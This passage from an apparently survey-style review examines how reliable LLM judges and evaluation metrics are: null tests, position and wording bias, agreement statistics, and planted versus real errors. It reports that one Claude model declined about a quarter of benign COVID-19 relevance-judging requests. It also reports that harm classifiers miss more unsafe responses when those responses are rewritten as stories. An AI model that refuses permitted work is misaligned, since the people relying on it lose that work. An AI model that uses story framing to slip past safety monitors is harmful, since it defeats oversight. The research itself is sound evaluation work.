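Their first study added two harder tests. They wrote ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required elements, such as the date, time, place, dress code and a contact for an invitation. A level 3 answer contains the first three elements and a level 4 answer contains the first four, so the level 4 answer is better by the checklist. This gave 60 pairs at the same level, which had the same elements in different wording, and a set of pairs that differed by one to five elements. The judge saw every pair in both orders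 and could always return a tie.

| Judge | Winner picked, identical answers | Winner picked, same level | Better answer picked, one element apart | Better answer picked, five apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 26% | 94% | 100% |

All three judges passed the null test on ordinary text, but two of them picked a winner nearly every time when equally good answers were worded differently. Qwen2.5-14B found the better answer at every step of the ladder, so that test alone would not show that the judge would almost always declare a winner between two equally good chatbots.

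Showing each pair in both orders also reveals where the false preferences come from. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs, so its verdict depended almost entirely on the order. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position both times in 32 pairs and the same answer both times in 27, which suggests that it also favored certain wordings. Qwen2.5-32B never favored the same answer twice. It chose the same position in 5 pairs, and in 21 it picked a winner in one order and returned a tie in the other. If $S$ is the share of pairs where the same answer wins twice, $P$ the share where the same position wins twice and $H$ the share with a winner in only one order, then

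$$\text{false preference rate} = S + P + \tfrac{1}{2}H$$

For Qwen2.5-32B this gives 0 + 5/60 + 10.5/60, or 0.258. Two judges with the same rate can need different remedies, because averaging over both orders would cancel a position effect but not a preference for certain wordings.

Llama 3.1 8B also picked a winner between two empty answers every time, and between two answers made only of spaces. Pooling all the identical pairs would give a rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the judge has trouble with ordinary text.

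Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false preference rate on same-level pairs fell from 0.258 to 0, but the share of one-element differences it detected fell from 0.94 to 0.50, because it now returned a tie for the rest. Which prompt is better depends on how often the answers are equally good. If $q$ is the share of same-level pairs in practice, all other pairs are one element apart, and every mistake costs the same, then the strict prompt makes fewer mistakes when

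$$0.50(1 - q) < 0.258q + 0.06(1 - q)$$

which holds only when $q$ is above about 0.63. Someone comparing two nearly identical versions of a chatbot may be in that situation, while someone choosing the best of several drafts usually isn't.

The strict prompt works much like a higher cut-off, but it may also have made the judge worse at telling answers apart. Two prompts are too few to separate these explanations, and Usami and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that this ability had not changed.

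### Why passing a null test is not enough

A judge that always returned a tie would pass the null test but be as useless as the constant metric. The null test can therefore reveal a faulty judge but can't show that a judge is good. That requires a second test with pairs where one answer is better.

In their main study, Usami and colleagues ran both tests on the same 102 tasks, none of which they had used in earlier experiments. The tasks came from RewardBench 2, a collection of questions with answers labeled as preferred or rejected. For each task, they paired the preferred answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with a rejected answer of similar length. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B with a neutral prompt, which asked for the better answer, and a strict one, which asked for a winner only if the advantage was large enough to matter. They later ran the same tasks on Qwen3.8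 Flash and gpt-oss-120b.

A judge passed the usefulness test if the confidence interval for how often it picked the preferred answer had a lower bound of at least 75%.

| Judge | Prompt | Winner picked, identical answers | Preferred answer picked | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 83.3% |
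| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | neutral | 0 of 102 | 91% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | strict | 0 of 102 | 90% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 87% | 82.4% |

Neither judge in the main study picked a winner between identical answers, but both failed the usefulness test under the strict prompt. Qwen3.6-35B missed by only half a percentage point, so its result shows little more than a slight weakening. Qwen2.5-32B missed by a wide margin, mostly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons. Its wrong choices also fell from 35 to 16, so someone who considers a wrong choice much worse than a tie might still prefer the strict prompt.

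The strict prompt did not cause the same failure on the two later judges. Qwen3.8 Flash lost about 1 percentage point and gpt-oss-120b about 2.5. The neutral version of gpt-oss-120b had the opposite problem. It passed the usefulness test but picked a winner between identical answers twice. That is 2% of cases, but with 102 tasks the true rate could be as high as 6%, above the 5% that the researchers allow. Even zero in 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to

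$$1 - 0.05^{1/102} = 2.9\%$$

A judge can also pass an audit overall and still be weak at the kind of task it is needed for. Usami and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B on 485 further tasks. It never picked a winner between identical answers, and it chose the preferred answer 86% of the time with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. Both prompts passed overall, but on the 77 tasks about following precise instructions, the figures were only 59% and 38%.

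The labels in RewardBench 2 are also open to dispute, so a tie may sometimes be more sensible than the labeled answer. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote 96 small programming tasks in which a program could check every allowed input. Each task had two correct solutions, written differently, and a faulty one. Qwen3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super returned a tie for every pair of correct solutions, in both orders, and all passed the usefulness test. These tasks were simple, and the results don't transfer to open-ended writing. In a follow-up, showing Qwen3.8 Flash a third solution that could not win lowered its rate of correct ties from 100% to 86% and raised its rate of correct choices from 92% to 98%.

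### The order of the answers

The order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of pairs for which swapping the answers changed the verdict, including changes between a winner and a tie.

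| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Human graders | 15% | 33% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict least often of the 13 models, and less often than people did. However, the human figure also includes disagreements between people, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The models' figures include random variation as well as order effects, because the judges ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness. As with the null test, a judge could get a perfect score, here 0%, by always returning a tie.

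The hard version resembles sampling several answers from one model and keeping the best, or using the judge's verdicts as a training signal, both of which depend on small differences. Feng and colleagues suspected that the models were applying different standards to different pairs, so they had the judge write one grading rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. This lowered the share of changed verdicts by 16%. Combining the votes of three different models also helped, usually by less. Debates between several copies of one model made the verdicts less consistent in most tests.

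### The wording of the instructions

To find out how much the wording of an instruction matters, researchers must separate its effect from random variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, do this by sending every item to the judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. One instruction might ask "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?" They then subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the same instruction from its agreement across the two:

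$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on the same wording}$$

The benchmark has 880 items from collections that people had already labeled. The judge decides whether a statement is true, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. The researchers ran 25 judges, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B, and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

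| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from its wider scale, because five grades leave more room for inconsistent ratings. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss shrank to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. Most disagreements on the original scale were by a single grade.

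Newer judges also changed their verdicts, by widely varying amounts. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, Kimi K3 lost 7.2 and Qwen3.8 27B lost 20.8, compared with 33.2 for the much older Llama 3 8B. Within one family of Qwen models, a model four times larger was not consistently more stable.

A judge can have a loss near zero without being stable. A judge that chose between two answers at random would agree with itself half the time, whether or not the wording changed, so its loss would be zero. In one set-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to this on coherence, with 63.0% agreement on the same wording and 62.8% across wordings. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

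The software used to run the model also affects the results. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through a program for AI agents, which sent the items in batches of fifty and hid the randomness setting, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge was less dependable.

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted a loss of more than 2 points as large enough to matter, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so they treated each company as one source of evidence. After this correction, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly above the threshold. Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for exactly the same judgment, and the 25 judges include no OpenAI model.

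A stable judge can still be inaccurate, since one that gave the same wrong answer under both wordings would have a perfect stability result. On coherence, only 6 of the 25 judges matched the human rating more than 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have been right 35% of the time. Refusals can also skew the results, because a program that drops them will leave out the most sensitive topics. One Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the requests in the relevance task, which draws on research about COVID-19, while most of the other judges declined none.

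A prompt wording that makes the judge stricter changes the average score, whereas changed verdicts on single items may cancel out. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, with 12 versions of the grading prompt that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this range came from small changes of wording, such as describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

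DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe of the six models under every prompt, but models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. The share of harmful responses varied most for copyright, by 39.6 points, probably because people could also disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is closest to the truth.

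A judge should give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded, but it should sometimes change its verdict when the definition of harm changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in view. A company with an unusual safety policy may therefore get verdicts based on the model's usual standard, even if the prompt includes that policy.

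Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none met their standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion. Detailed descriptions of the criteria usually made the judges steadier when the prompt changed slightly, but did little to make their quality estimates more reliable.

### The style of the answer

Judges also react to the style of the text they grade. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models that companies and researchers use to detect harmful output. They took 100 chatbot responses, half of which human annotators had labeled unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story. People who labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time, so the changes of style almost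 never affected whether people considered a response unsafe.

Bullet points made little difference to most judges, but stories changed the error rates considerably:

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, original | Unsafe responses missed, story | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge (Llama 2 13B) | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
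| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges missed more unsafe responses and flagged fewer safe ones when the text read like a story, as if their cut-off for calling a response harmful had been raised. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Much of this change doesn't show up in overall accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, while the share of unsafe responses it missed rose sixfold. Each miss rate is based on only 50 responses, so WildGuard missed five more cases and the HarmBench judge missed twelve more. A chatbot that tends to answer in stories could therefore appear safer than one that answers in lists, even if people would judge their responses equally harmful.

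## Real system outputs rated by people

An observational study compares a metric's scores with people's ratings of what several systems wrote for the same inputs. Most of the tests so far used deliberately altered texts instead. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated outputs, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

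TRUE, a 2022 benchmark, helped move factuality research from whole-system averages to single texts. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, TRUE treated correlation across systems as the wrong target because it doesn't show how often a single verdict is wrong. The benchmark converted the human labels in 11 existing data sets to yes or no and computed each metric's AUC over single texts. Large entailment models and metrics based on question generation and answering did far better than BERTScore, BARTScore and word overlap.

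The TRUE team also checked 80 hard cases by hand and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. The error rate across all 11 data sets is probably much lower, but a metric that gets one of those 35 cases right is marked wrong. For LLM judges that grade search results, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly recommends checking agreement label by label as well as by system ranking.

### Systems that are close in quality

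Whole-system scores still matter to developers who want to know whether a new model beats the old one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested how well eight automatic evaluators make that comparison. Most of these have an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and report how often the model wins. They are usually validated against Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

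Those validations include both very strong and very weak models, but developers usually compare two versions of the same model. Xu and colleagues therefore recomputed Kendall's coefficient using only pairs of models whose evaluator scores differed by no more than the typical improvement reported in recent papers.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Margin in points | Close pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
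| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | 2 | −0.140 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.869 means that about 93% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.196 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. For the length-controlled AlpacaEval, the coefficient rises to 0.517 with a margin of 5 points and 0.730 with a margin of 10. Close pairs test fine discrimination, much as adjacent levels of planted errors do. A judge that easily separates a strong chatbot from a weak one may be nearly useless for choosing between two training recipes.

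The exact figures are less certain than the trend. The margin applies to the evaluator's own scores, so the close pairs include cases where voters saw a clear difference but the evaluator gave similar scores. The Arena ranking is uncertain for models that are nearly level, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the reliability of its votes. Some figures probably come from only a few pairs. MixEval-Hard, for example, has a coefficient of exactly −1 at a margin of 0.3 points.

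The fixed reference model is part of the problem. If it is much stronger than both models under test, it beats both on almost every question, so their win rates are equally close to zero. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with real human votes, rankings by win rate against one reference still had a Kendall correlation of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the full Arena ranking. WildBench averages over three reference models and reached 0.455 on pairs less than 2 points apart, whereas none of the three references alone did better than 0. But it needs three times as many comparisons, and spreading AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references did not consistently improve results.

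### How often a system makes things up

Developers also use metrics to estimate how many of a system's claims are unsupported. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five metrics that decide whether a document supports a claim, using human-labeled claims from 11 data sets. The two best were GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for the task. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 77%, averaging the share of supported claims they accepted and the share of unsupported claims they rejected. But they often rejected different claims. On 5 of 14 data sets, counting four parts of one collection separately, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one rejected.

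Equal balanced accuracy can also lead to very different estimates of the error rate. Suppose a share $\pi$ of a system's claims is unsupported, and the metric rejects a share $c$ of these along with a share $f$ of the supported claims. The estimated error rate is then

$$c\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (c-f)\,\pi$$

People judged about 19.5% of the claims in one set of dialogue summaries to be unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 41% of the unsupported claims and 4% of the supported ones, so the formula gives an estimate of 11% unsupported. The smallest MiniCheck model rejected 63% of the unsupported claims and 25% of the supported ones, which gives an estimate of 32%. Both estimates match the averages that Godbole and Jia report. The two metrics had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 68.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68.8% for MiniCheck.

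The errors are larger for whole summaries, because a single rejected claim fails the summary. People found an unsupported claim in 49% of one system's summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% of them and the MiniCheck model flagged 79%.

The factor $c - f$ in the formula also shrinks the differences between systems. On a set of meeting summaries, the human-labeled error rates of six systems ranged from 11.8% to 22.4%, but Bespoke's estimates ranged only from 16.1% to 21.6%. Based on the human labels, 5 of the 15 pairs of systems had a statistically significant difference, and Bespoke detected none of these differences. Over the eight data sets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong for 26% of pairs about whether the two systems differed significantly, and Bespoke was wrong for 20%.

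None of the five metrics scored a system significantly higher when the human labels rated it significantly worse. Metrics did sometimes rank a pair in the opposite order to the labels, as Bespoke did for 4 of the 15 pairs on two data sets. Many of these reversals may be noise in the metric scores or the labels, since most pairs in these data sets were too close for the labels to separate.

If $c$ and $f$ were the same for every system, a metric would shrink the differences between systems but keep their order on average. In practice, both vary. On recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rates of small models by 7.3 points and those of large models by 0.8. Wording is one likely cause, because all five metrics tended to accept unsupported claims that copied many two-word sequences from the document and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A system that copies its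 source can therefore look more accurate than one that rewrites it. In long documents, metrics that process one chunk at a time also tend to reject true claims that combine facts from distant passages.

A small sample of human labels can correct much of the error in estimated error rates. Godbole and Jia tuned Bespoke's threshold on one system's outputs until the estimated error rate matched the rate from human labels, then applied that threshold to five other systems. On one set of answers, this reduced the average error of the estimates from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead increased the average error from 14.4 points to 20.2, so the best threshold for judging single claims may be a bad one for estimating error rates.

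### Raw agreement, chance and position

Pairwise judges add another complication, because two raters will often agree by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa for 21 judges released up to April 2026. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 human comparisons of chatbot answers; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs that have objectively correct labels; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives some of the results. Position bias is how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from 50% when the judge saw every MT-Bench pair in both orders.

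| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.44 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.192 |

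On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. If chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. Excluding ties can therefore make a judge look much better.

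Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all labels are the same. If two raters each approve 95% of outputs, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so an actual agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. This problem arose in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where human ratings of legal reasoning clustered at the top of the scale. It is safer to report raw agreement on all items, kappa and the label distribution together.

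The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. MT-Bench hardly separates the judges, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues then repeated the comparisons to see whether the judges gave stable verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, among the highest figures in the study. But across both orders, Qwen chose one position in about 69% of its verdicts and Gemini in 62.5%, where an unbiased judge would be at 50%. Repeat runs can't detect this bias, because a biased judge can give the same verdict every time. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models to keep the comparison even, and those judges may behave differently with it on.

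### Whose ratings count as correct

Human labels can be consistent and still be unsuitable. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared its scores separately with the expert and crowdworker ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the criterion, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A weak judge can't explain the difference, because the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's just as badly.

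Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so they were not rating at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. The choice of system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, the amount expected by chance. The crowd's ratings are therefore almost useless for comparing summarizers. The ceiling formula of Xiao and colleagues would not reveal this, because both panels' averages are reliable. The experts are not necessarily right either. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which may have increased their agreement.

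Averaging several raters' scores can also produce small differences that are unreliable. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, had people compare pairs of SummEval summaries that had already been rated. When the original averages were one whole grade apart, such as 1 and 2, people agreed with the original order in 88% of pairs. When the averages differed by only a fraction of a grade, such as 1 and 1.33, they agreed in 42%. A metric that orders such close pairs differently from the original ratings may therefore not be wrong.

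A metric can correlate strongly with human ratings and still give inaccurate scores. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test on business decisions, an LLM judge correlated better with the human evaluators than they did with one another, but it overrated the best systems and underrated the worst.

### Planted and natural errors compared

The best reason to use real outputs is that they contain the errors a metric will face in use, in realistic proportions, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), detectors trained on planted errors did very well on new planted errors, but on real one-sentence news summaries they did little better than always choosing the most common label. The metrics in *GO FIGURE* showed a similar drop. Ma and colleagues found with *BUMP* that errors planted by hand can be unrealistic too.

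Planted errors, on the other hand, have a known cause and a known answer, whereas raters may disagree about whether a real output contains an error at all. Radiologists agreed poorly on which errors matter even when the errors were planted, and deciding what counts as an error in an ordinary report is harder. Planting also makes it easier to collect enough examples of rare errors. If a system writes a wrong dose in one report out of 500, researchers would have to read about 50,000 reports to find 100 wrong doses.

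*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) creates errors without changing the system's text. The system answers questions on controversial topics from a list of arguments. It rarely made mistakes, so the researchers kept 312 correct answers as they were and edited the lists. Deleting an argument turns the passage about it into an unsupported addition, and inserting a new one creates an omission. These edits produced 667 faulty cases. The method only works for errors that involve a mismatch with the source, so it can't test fluency or internal contradictions.

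The two designs agree on several points, including a bias toward copied wording and against paraphrase. Godbole and Jia found this bias in real claims, and tests with planted errors and harmless rewrites revealed it separately. Planted edits also showed that AlignScore missed changed names and numbers. In response, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* added training examples that either reword a number, such as "100" to "one hundred", or change it to 101.

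Hu and colleagues tested the same seven general-purpose judges on human-rated SummEval summaries and on summaries with planted errors. The judges were right 81% to 84% of the time on pairs one grade apart on the human scale, and 60% to 67% of the time on pairs where one summary had a single extra planted error. The same four judges outperformed the other three on both tests.

When the judges had to assign grades from 1 to 5, their rankings differed between the human-rated and planted sets. GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with the human grades (kappa 0.34) but came sixth of seven on the planted set (kappa 0.62). All seven judges had much higher kappas on the planted set. One explanation is that an LLM, rather than people, assessed the planted summaries by comparing them with existing summaries on which people and strong LLMs already agreed, so the benchmark may have left out cases where judges and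 people differ. The human-rated set probably also had an uneven spread of grades, which lowers kappa.

Real data can also make a crude metric look better than it is. In *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades that people gave 45 solutions without knowing who wrote them, compared with 0.32 for sentence embeddings. With so few solutions, the 95% interval for BLEU is about 0.51 to 0.82, but even the low end is far better than its results on planted errors would suggest.

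The findings are compatible. Legal solutions differ greatly in how much of the model answer they cover. BLEU scores rise with that coverage, and the graders used the same model answer. When researchers reverse the meaning of a single word, coverage stays the same and the BLEU score barely changes. BLEU may therefore be adequate for separating full solutions from thin ones but useless for catching a solution that gets one decisive point backwards.

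### A protocol that combines both

A test could start from real errors and use controlled edits only where they are needed. The parts already exist in separate studies, and a combined version would look like this:

1. Collect outputs from several current systems, including some that are close in quality. Have at least three qualified readers mark every error and grade its severity for a stated use. Keep each reader's labels instead of only the average.
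2. Correct one real error at a time and change nothing else. The faulty and corrected texts form a minimal pair whose error a system really made.
3. Write a harmless variant of each text that changes about as many words as the correction did and keeps the same surrounding context. Two people should confirm that the meaning is intact.
4. Make milder and more serious versions of the same error, again with the same number of changed words, so that severity and the amount of edited text don't rise together.
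5. Plant errors that are serious but too rare to collect, and report them separately from the natural ones.
6. Choose the cut-off on one set of documents and test it on another.

The third and fourth steps would prevent the problem in *ReEvalMed*, where context length and severity were confounded. The first step lets a developer check how often each error occurs, and so work out how many bad outputs the metric would miss.

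The results should include the share of errors caught, the share of harmless variants accepted, the share of ladders in the right order, and each system's estimated and true error rates. System comparisons should report close pairs separately. Tests of LLM judges should also present every pair in both orders and repeat the calls. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs and at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels.

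Sample size matters most for the severity levels, where earlier tests had the fewest items. If a metric's true accuracy is 80%, a test needs about 250 independent items to estimate it to within 5 points. Four severity levels would therefore need 1,000 items, or 3,000 readings with three readers per item. A test with 60 items per level would need about a quarter as many readings and estimate accuracy to within about 10 points. That is enough to detect a metric that gets the order of severity badly wrong, but not to choose between two good ones. The versions of one document are not independent, so the uncertainty estimate should resample whole documents, as Narayanan did with articles.

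Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four LLM judges rate answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. On average, the criterion ratings left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each player one number, produced a very stable ranking that hid this uncertainty. Publishing the raw verdicts and an interval for each system alongside the ranking would show it.
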